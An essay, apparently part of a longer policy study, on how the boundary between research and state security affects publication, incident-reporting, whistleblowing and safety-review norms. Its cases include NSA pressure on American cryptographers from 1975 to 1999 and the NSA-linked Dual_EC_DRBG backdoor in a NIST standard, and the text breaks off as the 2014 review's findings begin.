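# How the separation between research and state security shapes safety norms

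## The boundary between research and state security, and four safety norms

Dual-use research produces results that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, or both civilian and military ones. The same work on a virus can help a vaccine maker and a weapons program. Ciphers protect bank transfers as well as messages that intelligence agencies would like to read. Universities and companies do much of this research, as does state security, meaning a state's armed forces, intelligence agencies and weapons programs, and the bodies that enforce secrecy for them.

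Research and state security differ mostly in who may know the results and who gives the orders. A university chemist publishes, answers to a department and a funder, and talks to colleagues abroad. A chemist in a weapons laboratory needs official permission to read the files and separate permission to publish, and answers to people whose first job is defense. Countries draw this line in different places, and so do fields within one country. Permeability is how easily people, money, information and authority cross the line, and in which direction.

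A safety norm is a practice that people in a field expect of one another to limit harm, whether or not a law requires it. The permeability of the boundary between research and state security could plausibly affect four such norms, which concern what researchers publish, whether laboratories and companies report accidents, whether staff can raise an alarm, and whether the people who check safety are independent of the people they check.

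### What crosses, and in which direction

In the United States in 2026, people, money, information and authority all cross the boundary between research and state security. Outside scientists take temporary posts in federal agencies, a practice that the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) encourages. The Pentagon pays for basic research on campuses. Researchers with federal grants meet military and intelligence staff, "at classified levels where appropriate" in the strategy's words, to learn what those staff need. In October, the Pentagon used its authority to tell 30 universities to examine their foreign partnerships or risk losing federal money, as Peck (2026) reported in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*. The order had force because the universities already received federal money, which shows how hard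 it is to keep the channels apart.

The direction in which authority crosses the boundary matters as much as how much of it crosses. In 2019 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a civilian health agency, used its authority over a military institution when it halted work on dangerous pathogens at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. It would make little sense to count this together with an arrangement like the one in which American cryptographers sent papers to the National Security Agency for review before publication. Both make the boundary more permeable, but only the first gives an outsider the power to stop dangerous work.

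### The tools of secrecy

Classification legally restricts information to people the state has cleared to see it. The official permission is called a security clearance, and a person or a company site can hold one. Ordinarily, an official has to decide that a particular piece of information is secret. Even with a clearance, a person may see only the classified information they need for their job.

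Under the US Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, information about nuclear weapons design and the production of bomb material is secret from the moment someone thinks of it. This "born classified" rule covers even private research done without federal help (Congressional Research Service, *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, 2006). The government relied on the rule in 1979 when it sued to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The lawyer James Goodale objected in the *New York Law Journal* that the theory required no proof that anyone had classified the article's contents or leaked them (*'Born Classified'*, 1979). The government dropped the suit after a newspaper printed similar material, so no higher court decided whether the government can use the rule to block a magazine article.

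The government can also keep patent applications secret. The patent office screens applications and passes sensitive ones to defense agencies. If an agency head thinks publication would harm national security, the office must issue a secrecy order, which lasts a year and can be renewed at the agency's request (USPTO, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, 2025). The order bars the inventor from disclosing the invention, with penalties of fines, prison or loss of the patent. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, calculates that an average of 6,115 such orders were in force each year over a recent five-year period. Most applied to government inventors and contractors, and only about 15 new ones a year applied to private inventors. The list of subjects that trigger a review is itself secret, and the last readable version, from 1971, includes inflatable boats.

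An inventor can ask for release from the order, but a defense agency decides the request, and the inventor may not know why the order was imposed. The patent office expects about five such requests a year. *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980), a House committee report, grouped these orders with nuclear data and cryptography. The grouping is apt because in all three areas the state tried to control ideas it had neither paid for nor produced.

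Export controls require a license to send listed goods, software or technical information abroad or to share them with foreigners. The goods can be ordinary commercial products. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), for instance, adds license requirements for advanced chips bound for overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and other listed countries. Teaching a foreign student a controlled technique in an American laboratory can also count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export". So can sending a manuscript to a foreign journal. In 2012 the Dutch government made virologists obtain an export license before they sent a bird flu paper to an American journal.

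### The Corson report and the 1985 directive

In the early 1980s the Defense Department tried to use export rules to limit what foreign students and scientists could hear in American classrooms and at conferences. Universities objected. The department and the National Science Foundation then sponsored a study by a panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The National Academies published the study as *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982).

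The panel agreed that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology on a large scale and that some of the losses had done damage. But the panel "was shown no documented examples" in which open scientific communication had directly caused a critical loss. Espionage, equipment purchases and illegal trade mattered more. The panel explained that a published result seldom tells anyone how to build something. People gain practical know-how by working for months beside those who have it, so the panel worried more about long-term visitors to laboratories than about journals. It also suspected that Soviet secrecy made the information Soviet spies collected less useful, because compartmentalization might keep findings that Soviet scientists understood from reaching weapons designers.

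Against this modest risk the panel set the cost of control. Researchers who cannot read one another's work repeat mistakes and miss errors that outside critics would catch. The panel therefore preferred "security by accomplishment", staying ahead by doing better science, to security through secrecy. It recommended that nearly all university research stay open and that the government classify the rare project that needed it. For a few gray areas it proposed something in between, and only where a technology met four tests at once:

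- It was moving quickly from basic science to application.
- It had direct military uses, or was dual-use and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant near-term advantage.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources guarded it equally well.

Some microelectronics research qualified as a gray area, but research on monoclonal antibodies did not, because the panel saw no significant military use for it. In a gray area, the contract could bar nationals of named countries from the project and give the funding agency 60 days to ask for changes to a manuscript. The agency could block publication only by classifying the work.

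President Reagan responded in September 1985 with the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189. It has no gray tier between unrestricted and classified research. It defines fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly, as distinct from proprietary research and product development. These results are to remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded work, the agency must use classification, and it has to consider this before awarding the grant. An official uneasy about a project must therefore either classify it, knowing that many universities will then refuse it, or leave it unrestricted.

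The directive made an exception for restrictions that existing statutes allow. Lewis Branscomb, then chief scientist of IBM, welcomed the directive in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (*Physics Today*) but warned that this exception, which included export control law, "bears watching". Rosemary Chalk (1986), in *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, was less trusting and found a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. The export rules did come to exempt fundamental research, but only if the researchers have accepted no national security restrictions. The Congressional Research Service adds that government review before publication forfeits the exemption. A laboratory that agreed to the Corson panel's 60-day review would therefore risk losing it.

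NSDD-189 is still in force. The Pentagon reaffirmed it in guidance released in August 2025, according to COGR (2025), an association of research universities. The guidance presumes that Pentagon-funded basic research is fundamental, and that applied research is too if it is done on a campus. *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, also treats the directive as current, but says that its premise that openness is a strategic advantage is under pressure.

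The new restrictions limit whom researchers can work with more than what they can publish. Since fiscal year 2026, the Defense Department, now called the Department of War, may not fund fundamental research that involves collaboration with foreign institutions listed as security concerns. In July 2026, the National Science Foundation replaced case-by-case review with a full ban on using its money for work with restricted groups, according to WashU's *Federal Agency Updates Digest* (2026). An American physicist can still publish everything, but may not be able to use a federal grant to write the paper with a colleague in Beijing. The Corson panel would have allowed some such exclusions, but only for technologies that met all four tests, whereas the Defense Department's ban depends on the partner, regardless of the subject.

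### What each norm needs

A field's publication norm may expect researchers to share their results but withhold dangerous ones. Researchers can withhold results without a security agency. Before the United States entered the Second World War, physicists working on nuclear fission voluntarily stopped publishing because they feared helping Germany build a bomb. The norm does need someone who can judge the danger, a rule that authors know before they start, and enough readers with access to find mistakes.

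Incident reporting means telling a regulator, other developers or the public about an accident or near miss. People do it when a report is unlikely to ruin them and someone will use it. American aviation has had a workable system since 1976. Pilots send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for honest mistakes that pilots report promptly. Secrecy can undermine this kind of system because the person reporting may not be free to describe what happened, and other laboratories with the same faulty equipment may have no right to hear about it.

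Whistleblowing is an insider's disclosure of danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. It depends on having such a recipient and on protection from retaliation. When work is classified, insiders can lawfully disclose it only to people with clearances, which excludes journalists and most colleagues. Classification also weakens the protection. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the merits of a decision to deny a clearance, and many jobs require one. Security rules sometimes lead institutions to create reporting channels. Mayer Brown advises universities to set up internal whistleblower mechanisms because a university that breaks the security terms of a federal grant risks a fraud suit. However, those channels are meant to catch breaches of contract, and an unsafe experiment may not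 be one.

Safety-team independence means that the people who check safety can see the evidence, report it and stop work without permission from those they check. In secret work, they need a clearance from state security to see the evidence. To stop work, they need formal power, which sponsors are often reluctant to give. Under the White House's 2026 strategy, agencies are to treat advisory boards as sources of advice and not let them impose requirements on programs, even in effect. A program can therefore continue despite the objections of a safety board on those terms.

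Norms can also fail when no one is hiding anything. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "structural secrecy" for the way an organization's divisions keep people from learning about and understanding a danger. Vaughan studied the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart in 1986. The night before the launch, engineers at the contractor Morton Thiokol argued that cold weather could keep the rubber seals in the booster rockets from working. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who gave the final approval never heard about the argument. Specialists had worked in separate units, and reports had become shorter and more confident as they moved up the hierarchy. Vaughan also found that NASA's safety staff depended for information and resources on the agency they were checking.

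Classification adds legal barriers to the many ordinary ones an organization already has, so it can be expected to worsen structural secrecy. But NASA is a civilian agency, and most of what went wrong there had nothing to do with state secrets. When a warning inside a military laboratory fails to reach the people who need it, the cause may be the secrecy rules or simply the ordinary barriers of a large organization.

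### Three answers

One answer is that separation protects safety norms. The Corson panel's point about errors supports this, although the panel meant scientific mistakes and said little about accidents. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a study of near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that the discipline and isolation of military organizations encourage excessive loyalty and secrecy, so that units protect their reputations and learn too little from their failures. If Sagan is right, reporting and independent checking should weaken as security agencies gain authority over research.

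Others argue that close ties between research and state security make up for what norms lack. Scientists rarely know who is trying to steal or misuse their work, but intelligence agencies sometimes do, and the state can enforce rules that a professional society can only request. The White House makes roughly this case in its strategy, arguing that foreign governments exploit open research and promising laboratories more counterintelligence support. Some scholarship on military safety also supports this side, though it rests on discipline and training more than on knowledge of threats. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts studied flight operations on American aircraft carriers in the 1980s and found a very dangerous workplace with a remarkably good safety record. Even the most junior sailor on deck could halt a landing, a degree of power that few civilian laboratories give a technician.

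The third possibility is that permeability matters less than it seems to, and that courts, press freedom, commercial interest and the size of a field explain most of the differences. The economist Amartya Sen similarly argued that famines do not occur in functioning democracies, partly because a free press and elections force governments to respond. A free press and elections may have a similar effect on laboratory accidents. Commercial interest can also produce silence without state involvement, since a company has its own reasons to keep an embarrassing failure quiet. Field size matters because word of mouth can be enough for fifty people who all know each other, but a field of fifty thousand needs written forms and an office to review them.

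Nine cases can test these answers only roughly. The Soviet Union and the United States differed in their courts, newspapers and economies as well as in how permeable the boundary between research and state security was, so a contrast between them fits the first and third answers about equally well. Comparisons within one country, or within one field before and after a rule changed, provide stronger evidence.

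The cases are also ones that left good records, which biases the sample. Open institutions look accident-prone because they report their accidents, while a closed laboratory with a clean record may be safe or may not report them. Failures that stayed secret are missing, and they are probably most common where secrecy is strongest, which makes close ties between research and state security look safer than they are. Attacks that intelligence agencies secretly prevented are also missing, which biases the record in the other direction.

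## American cryptographers and the National Security Agency, 1975 to 1999

For much of the twentieth century the American government treated cryptography, the design of codes and ciphers, as government work. The National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign ciphers and designs American ones, had a near-monopoly on it by the early 1950s, according to an internal NSA lecture of July 1981. By the mid-1970s banks were moving money between computers over telephone lines, and a few university researchers had begun working out how to protect those transfers.

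Until 1976, two people who wanted to exchange secret messages had to share a secret key in advance. That year, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford described public-key cryptography, in which anyone can lock a message with the recipient's public key, and the recipient unlocks it with a related private key. The NSA feared that foreign governments would adopt such ciphers and that it could then no longer read their messages.

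The NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, already regarded the idea of public-key cryptography as classified, according to *Whitfield Diffie*, a Department of Defense historical article. But Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to classified material. In 1977 Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman of MIT devised a public-key system called RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring the product of two large prime numbers. They offered a copy of their report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for one.

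The NSA had good reasons to worry about the publication of cryptographic research. In *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, an appendix to the Corson report, Wallerstein (1982) explains that publication could show foreign governments that their ciphers were weak, or reveal principles that American cipher machines used. Some machines in use in 1982 dated from shortly after the Second World War, and the agency was designing others to last through 2030. In *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, Pierce (1984) credits the NSA with reading the Soviet Union's confidential negotiating positions during the 1972 arms talks. The agency could easily lose such access, because the other side only had to change its cipher.

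### The Meyer letter

In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the professional society that had published Hellman's papers. He warned that publishing articles on encryption could break the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the weapons export rules that also covered cryptographic devices and related technical data. Hellman's group was about to present more work at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University. Meyer gave only a home address, but reporters at the journal *Science* discovered that he worked for the NSA. The Senate Intelligence Committee later concluded that he had acted on his own.

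Hellman asked Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, whether it was safe to go ahead. According to Corrigan-Gibbs (2014) in Stanford's alumni magazine, Schwartz thought publication was legal because neither the Atomic Energy Act nor the presidential order on classification covered unclassified work on ciphers. The government might try to prosecute under the arms export law, but it was unclear whether the case would survive a free speech challenge. If the case did survive, Schwartz told Hellman, Stanford would pay for the defense but could not pay the fine or go to jail for him.

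Two of the papers were by Hellman's students Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig. Schwartz advised them not to speak, since they were not Stanford employees and a long court case would hurt a student more than a tenured professor. At first they wanted to present anyway, but after talking to their families they agreed to stand on the stage while Hellman read their papers. The government took no action.

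Hellman had tried to avoid this kind of confrontation by asking the NSA which topics to stay away from. Its staff would not say, presumably because a list of sensitive topics would itself have revealed sensitive information.

The legal threat was also weaker than it looked. In May 1978 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel told the president's science adviser that the arms regulations were unconstitutional where they required permission to disclose cryptographic ideas that private scientists had developed. It added that a narrow review requirement with proper safeguards might be lawful. Researchers did not learn of this opinion until a House subcommittee released it in February 1980. The NSA's director, Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, told the subcommittee that he disagreed with it.

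### Two secrecy orders

George Davida, an engineer at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, used a grant from the National Science Foundation (NSF) to design a cipher device for protecting computers. A university foundation applied for a patent on it in October 1977. On April 21, 1978, Davida received a secrecy order, issued at the NSA's request, that threatened two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described the device to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, end date or method of appeal.

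The secrecy order was hard to obey at a university. Davida told the House of Representatives that he first heard of it by telephone, with students in the room who could not help listening. The order required him to name the people who had received his technical report, but the department secretary might already have sent it to anyone who asked. He worried that he would have to prove he had not leaked his own work. The chancellor protested, newspapers across the country took up the story, and in June the patent office withdrew the order in a single paragraph.

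At about the same time, a group of inventors in Seattle led by Carl Nicolai received a secrecy order on a cheap scrambler that would keep others from listening to telephone and radio conversations. Nicolai publicly accused the NSA of wanting to limit Americans' privacy, and the patent office lifted the order in October.

Inman called the Davida order a bureaucratic mistake by middle managers, since the material was already public. In the scrambler case, the NSA's reviewers had disagreed, and Inman had personally decided to "err on the side of national security". He also said that if Davida had published in a journal, the question of an order would not have come up. He meant this as reassurance, but it implied that an inventor worried about a secrecy order would do best to publish first and forgo the patent.

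The NSA then changed its procedure so that a board of senior staff had to approve each request for an order. It rescinded 62 orders in one year, and by 1980 it had only seven in force, six of them on inventions more than 40 years old. Bad publicity and a new director willing to admit a mistake led to these changes, without any court forcing them.

### Who would pay for the research

The NSA also tried to influence research through the grants that funded it. In 1975 a scientist with a National Science Foundation grant told the foundation that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Fred Weingarten, the official in charge, held up new grants while the foundation's lawyers checked, and they found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited Weingarten and suggested that a presidential directive gave the agency control of the field. He replied that the lawyers had found no directive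 covering research, and one of the visitors said the agency would have to get a law passed.

Weingarten agreed to let the NSA review grant proposals, but he would accept only technical criticism with reasons, not "Don't support this but I can't tell you why". When the NSA wrote to thank the foundation for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants, Weingarten's superior noted in a memo that he had made no such agreement.

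The arrangement came under strain in August 1980. An NSF official telephoned Adleman, a co-inventor of RSA, to say that the foundation would not fund parts of his proposal because of an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called and offered NSA funding for the work. Adleman refused. He had applied to a civilian agency, and he wondered what would happen if he took the NSA's money and the NSA then classified his results.

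The foundation gave Adleman the grant that December on the condition that he show it any result he thought might need classification before publishing, and wait up to 60 days for a decision. MIT objected when Rivest's grant came up, because its researchers already sent their cryptography papers to the NSA when they sent them to colleagues for comment. MIT and the foundation negotiated softer wording, and Rivest received his grant in September 1981.

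Pierce concluded from this history that the NSA had gained control of the foundation's cryptography funding. That seems too strong, because in the best-documented dispute the researcher got the civilian money he wanted. The NSA's reviewers also failed to recognize the most important project from its grant application. According to an internal NSA history that Corrigan-Gibbs quotes, an earlier proposal from Rivest was so general that the agency "did not spot the threat", and the resulting grant helped pay for RSA.

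### The Public Cryptography Study Group

Inman first wanted a law for cryptography like the "born classified" rule in the Atomic Energy Act. The internal history describes the bill as "dead on arrival", because Congress wanted fewer Pentagon restrictions on trade and the Carter administration wanted to protect academic freedom. Inman then turned to persuasion, giving the first press interview by any NSA director and asking universities for a dialogue.

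The American Council on Education, an association of universities, set up the nine-member Public Cryptography Study Group, which first met in March 1980. Most members were mathematicians, computer scientists and university administrators, and one was the NSA's general counsel. The NSA asked the group to accept on faith that publication could sometimes harm national security, since it could not show the evidence to people without clearances. The members voted seven to one to consider some form of restraint on that basis. The House committee criticized the members for that vote and complained that, as late as September 1980, no one had given them the Justice Department's opinion.

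The group rejected compulsory review and proposed a voluntary trial. The NSA would define the sensitive topics after consulting the technical societies. Authors working on them would send the agency a manuscript when they submitted it to a journal. The agency would return it promptly with any requests for changes or delay, and would explain these requests "to the extent feasible". An author who objected could take the case to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the president's science adviser. Authors and journals could ignore the process, including the committee's advice.

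The appeal committee is the closest thing to an independent check in this history. The NSA would not have held a majority on it, but a draft of the plan required all five members to have security clearances.

Davida, the group's only dissenter, argued that no one could reliably separate basic research from knowledge useful in a working cipher. At the House hearings he had pointed out that, with a microprocessor, an engineer could turn an abstract procedure into an encryption machine almost overnight. He also expected a voluntary system to lead to a compulsory one, and he expected the NSA to cite the group's report as proof that controls were needed. An NSF advisory committee took a similar view in 1981. It was willing to inform the NSA about papers but not to wait for approval, and it wanted "clean separation" between funding research and handling security, as The Christian Science Monitor's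 *A 'threat' to free research* reported.

By 1982 the NSA had reviewed about 46 papers and judged that two had implications for national security. Wallerstein says that it settled both cases to everyone's satisfaction. The agency was still uneasy, mainly about the possibility of a "blockbuster" paper. Authors sent manuscripts to journals and to the NSA at the same time, so referees might see a real breakthrough before the agency had read it.

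### How the review lapsed

Accounts of what happened next conflict. In 1984, Pierce judged that the system had failed and quoted the journalist James Bamford as saying that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that it ran for about a decade and then "fell apart". Yet the National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) states that the system "remains in effect" and that it has led to few requests for changes and had no lasting chilling effect on research.

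These accounts conflict less than they seem to. The field published fewer than 100 papers a year, so 46 manuscripts is too many for a system that everyone ignored, although MIT sent everything and may account for a good share of them. Because the review had no legal force, no one had to repeal it, and it could still exist on paper in 1996, long after most authors had stopped thinking about it. Inman organized the system, so his account is probably the best guide to when it stopped mattering, which would be around 1990.

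Inman blamed the "explosion" of uses for cryptography. As companies and new researchers entered the field, fewer of them had any relationship with the NSA, and the agency had no way to stop a manuscript that had started to circulate. In 1989 Merkle, by then at Xerox, wrote a paper on new ciphers. Xerox decided not to publish it after the NSA objected, but a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy activist, who posted it on the internet.

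Wallerstein had seen in 1982 that the arrangement depended on unusual conditions:

- Cryptography had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year.
- The NSA used cryptography every day and was competent to judge a paper.
- Few papers caused any problem.

He warned that other sciences did not meet these conditions, so officials would find it much harder to judge the possible effects of a single paper. Within a decade, cryptography itself no longer met the first condition. The second is just as hard to meet. In biology, for instance, no agency reads papers with the combination of expertise and daily practical use that the NSA has in cryptography. Reviewers who cannot tell a dangerous result from a harmless one will either block too many papers or miss the dangerous ones.

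While the review lasted, the NSA found other ways to influence civilian cryptography. The Office of Naval Research agreed to coordinate its grants with the agency. The NSA also helped shape the Data Encryption Standard, a cipher that the government issued in 1977 for its own unclassified data and that banks widely adopted. It asked IBM, which had designed the cipher, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and they settled on 56. Each bit removed halves the number of possible keys, so the compromise made a brute-force search 256 times easier than at 64 bits. In 1979 Inman denied that the agency had tampered with the standard to weaken it, calling the charge "totally false". Corrigan-Gibbs describes this denial as misleading at best. But the National Research Council found that some of the NSA's other changes had strengthened the cipher against an attack that few outsiders knew about. Users could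 not tell at the time which changes helped them, and the same problem arose in the 2000s with Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator.

### The same discovery in Britain

Three mathematicians at GCHQ discovered public-key cryptography before the Americans did. James Ellis showed in 1970 that it was possible in principle. According to a Columbia University page, Clifford Cocks devised a variant of RSA in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found an equivalent of Diffie and Hellman's method a few months later. GCHQ kept their work secret until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

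In July 1976 Ellis wrote in a classified paper that Diffie and Hellman's idea could work but that they had little notion of how to do it. They had a working method a month later. Secrecy prevented Ellis from joining the discussion and Diffie and Hellman from learning that the problem had a solution.

The secrecy does not seem to have benefited Britain or its allies much. Schneier notes in *The Secret Story of Nonsecret Encryption* that the first military device known to use public-key cryptography, an American secure telephone, appeared only in the 1980s, long after the academic work. According to the Columbia page, however, work on the telephone apparently began in the mid-1970s, which lends some support to Inman's unproven claim that the NSA had the idea a decade before Diffie and Hellman. Either way, banks and ordinary computer users did not benefit from the idea until outsiders published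 it.

Publication also exposed mistakes. Merkle and Hellman had designed another public-key system, based on a puzzle about which objects exactly fill a knapsack. Shamir showed how to break it in 1982, before it was widely used. The British researchers had far fewer colleagues to look for such errors.

NSA mathematicians kept their discoveries secret too, so the contrast is not simply between an open country and a closed one. The United States differed in having a group of university researchers who worked on ciphers with civilian funding and had no obligations to the intelligence agencies.

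### Bernstein and the export rules

By the 1990s researchers could publish papers with little trouble, but exporting software was harder. An encryption program is both text that people can read and a tool that encrypts messages, and the export rules treated it as a weapon. According to the National Research Council, in 1996 companies still needed a State Department license to export most encryption products with keys longer than 40 bits. American companies therefore either sold a weaker version abroad or weakened the product for everyone.

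Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at Berkeley, asked the State Department in 1992 whether he could publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. Officials replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a license. Bernstein sued in 1995 with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. In *Bernstein v. United States*, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled in 1996 that source code, the form in which programmers write software, is speech that the First Amendment protects. Later that year she struck down the licensing rules as they applied to Bernstein, because they set no firm deadline for a decision and did not provide for prompt review in court. Justice Department lawyers had reached much the same conclusion about cryptographic ideas in 1978.

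The victory was less complete than its reputation suggests. President Clinton had just moved commercial encryption from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's, so Bernstein also had to challenge the new rules. He won again in 1997, and a federal appeals panel upheld that ruling by two votes to one in May 1999. The full court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and a judge dismissed the case in 2003 without a final ruling on them. Another federal judge had sided with the government in 1996, in a suit over a computer disk containing source code from a book that anyone could legally export.

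The White House announced looser export rules for encryption in September 1999, and they took effect in January 2000. Companies could sell encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a technical review, and programmers could post source code online if they notified the government. By then more than half the members of the House had sponsored a bill to loosen the rules, and software companies had complained for years about sales lost to foreign competitors. Walling, Parker and Wood (1981) had predicted such losses in *Impacts of Federal Policy Options for Nonmilitary Cryptography*, a study for the Commerce Department. They had also argued that poorly protected civilian computers were themselves a danger to national security.

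The NSA came to share part of that view. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) dates the change to the mid-1990s, when the agency went from delaying civilian cryptography to helping protect private communications, though not consistently. Inman also changed his mind. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the harm he had feared was smaller than he expected, because for a long time few people outside governments wanted strong ciphers. He said that today he would care more about how quickly researchers could get them into use. His estimate of the harm is the best available, but no outsider can check which foreign messages the NSA became unable to read.

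### Separation, courts or commerce

There was too little commercial demand for cryptography at the time to explain why researchers won the freedom to publish. American exports of cryptographic devices came to $800,000 in fiscal 1978, and Inman recalled that the main early buyers outside government were drug dealers. No court had ruled on a cryptography paper either, but expectations about the courts mattered a great deal. Schwartz's advice to Hellman depended on them, and Hellman thought the First Amendment would have made even a new law hard to enforce.

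Free speech law only partly explains why the cryptographers fared well. The First Amendment also protected an optical engineering conference in San Diego, but when federal agencies threatened to use the same arms regulations against it in August 1982, the organizers withdrew more than 100 unclassified papers. The cryptographers did better partly because their universities were prepared to defend them and their civilian funder insisted on hearing reasons. Separation from state security therefore probably did the most to protect research papers, and the prospect of losing in court made the NSA more cautious about challenging that separation.

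Bernstein's lawsuit put pressure on the government, but a ruling for him would mainly have protected people who published source code. The 2000 rules went further and let companies export finished commercial software, which the industry and its allies in Congress had been asking for.

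## A weakened encryption standard and the independence of its reviewers

By 2000 the NSA had largely lost its fight to control what cryptographers published and sold, but it still influenced which ciphers people used. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a civilian agency in the Commerce Department, sets encryption standards for the American government's unclassified systems, and companies and foreign governments adopt many of these standards. The law requires NIST to consult the NSA, which has far more cryptographers but also has the job of breaking ciphers. From 2006 to 2014 one NIST standard included Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that the NSA had designed and whose output it could very probably predict.

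### How the back door worked

Encryption programs need unpredictable numbers, especially to make keys. Even the strongest cipher is useless if an attacker can work out the key. Computers collect a little true randomness, for example from the timing of keystrokes, and a generator stretches it into a long stream of numbers. The generator keeps a secret number, its state, from which it computes each output and then the next state. Anyone who learns the state can compute every later output.

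Dual_EC_DRBG used two public constants, P and Q, which are points on an elliptic curve. Multiplying a point by a whole number means adding it to itself that many times, using a rule for adding points on the curve. This is easy even when the number is huge, but working out the number from the result is practically impossible. At each step, the generator multiplied Q by its state to get the output, and P by its state to get the next state.

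If P and Q have no known relationship, an output reveals nothing useful. But someone choosing the constants could pick a secret number d and set P equal to d times Q, and nobody else could find d by studying P and Q. Multiplying an output by d would then give the generator's next state. The generator held back 16 bits of each output, so an eavesdropper who knew d had to try about 65,000 possibilities, which is trivial for a computer.

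### Two warnings before 2006, and one after

The generator reached NIST through X9, a standards committee for the financial industry, whose draft included it from 2003. The NSA supplied the design and the constants. *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), an outside review by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, reports that in October 2004 NIST staff asked a contractor where the constants came from and were told that the NSA had said not to talk about it. By 2005 members of the X9 committee knew that the constants could hide a back door.

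Researchers also found that the output was biased, like a weighted die. NIST could have fixed this by making the generator discard more bits, which would also have made the back door impractical to use. The NSA said the fix was unnecessary, and NIST accepted this. It published the standard in 2006, with Dual_EC_DRBG as one of four approved generators. In March 2007 a revision added a step to the algorithm. Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*, a site run by cryptographers, explains that the back door had been hard to exploit when users mixed in extra input, and that the new step removed this difficulty.

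In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft explained the back door in a short talk at Crypto, the field's main conference. They were careful not to accuse anyone of using it. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier publicized their finding in *Wired* that November. NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone knew the secret number, and so had no plans to withdraw the algorithm.

### Why the warning changed so little

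Shumow and Ferguson had proved that a back door was possible. NIST wanted evidence that one existed, which only a leak from the NSA could provide. NIST staff later told the reviewers that the agency had asked "Do we think there is a trapdoor?" when it should have asked whether to approve an algorithm that could have one.

NIST also had an apparent remedy, since users could generate their own constants. But the standard advised against this, and a product needed the original constants to pass the government's certification tests. NIST knew of no one who had asked to certify different ones. The Defense Department was already using the generator, and the NSA argued for protecting existing investments. The Belgian cryptographer Bart Preneel, one of the reviewers, found this argument very weak, because two computers can communicate even if they use different random number generators.

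Most cryptographers had little reason to keep opposing the generator. *Dual EC* (Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen, 2015) points out that it was biased and much slower than its alternatives, so it was easy to assume that nobody would choose it. But more than 50 certified products included it, and it was the default in some versions of BSAFE, a software toolkit from RSA Security. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million to make the generator the default. The company denied knowingly weakening its products.

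How much traffic the NSA could read this way remains unclear. According to Project Bullrun, some products were much harder to attack than others. In OpenSSL, a free encryption library, a bug stopped the generator from working, and for years no one complained.

### The Snowden documents and the withdrawal

In September 2013 newspapers published NSA documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former contractor. The documents described a program, with a budget of about $250 million a year, to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. The New York Times reported that internal NSA memos appeared to confirm that the agency had engineered the flaw Shumow and Ferguson found. Within days NIST advised against using the generator, and in April 2014 it removed the generator from the draft of a revised standard.

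The case against the NSA is strong but circumstantial. The agency has never published the secret value d or admitted to having it. Michael Wertheimer, then its research director, wrote in 2015 that the agency's failure to drop support for the algorithm after 2007 was "regrettable". He conceded poor judgment but did not admit that there was a back door.

A back door of this kind is dangerous even to a country that trusts its intelligence agencies. In 2015 Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment, found unauthorized code in its firewalls. Juniper had used Dual_EC_DRBG with its own value of Q, and an intruder had replaced that value with another, which probably allowed the intruder to decrypt customers' traffic. The 2014 reviewers had warned that someone inside a company could do this.

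### What the reviewers found in 2014

NIST's director asked the advisory committee to review how the agency made cryptographic standards. The committee recruited seven outside experts, including Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA, and Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton. Federal law on advisory groups did not let the seven write a joint report, so each wrote separately.

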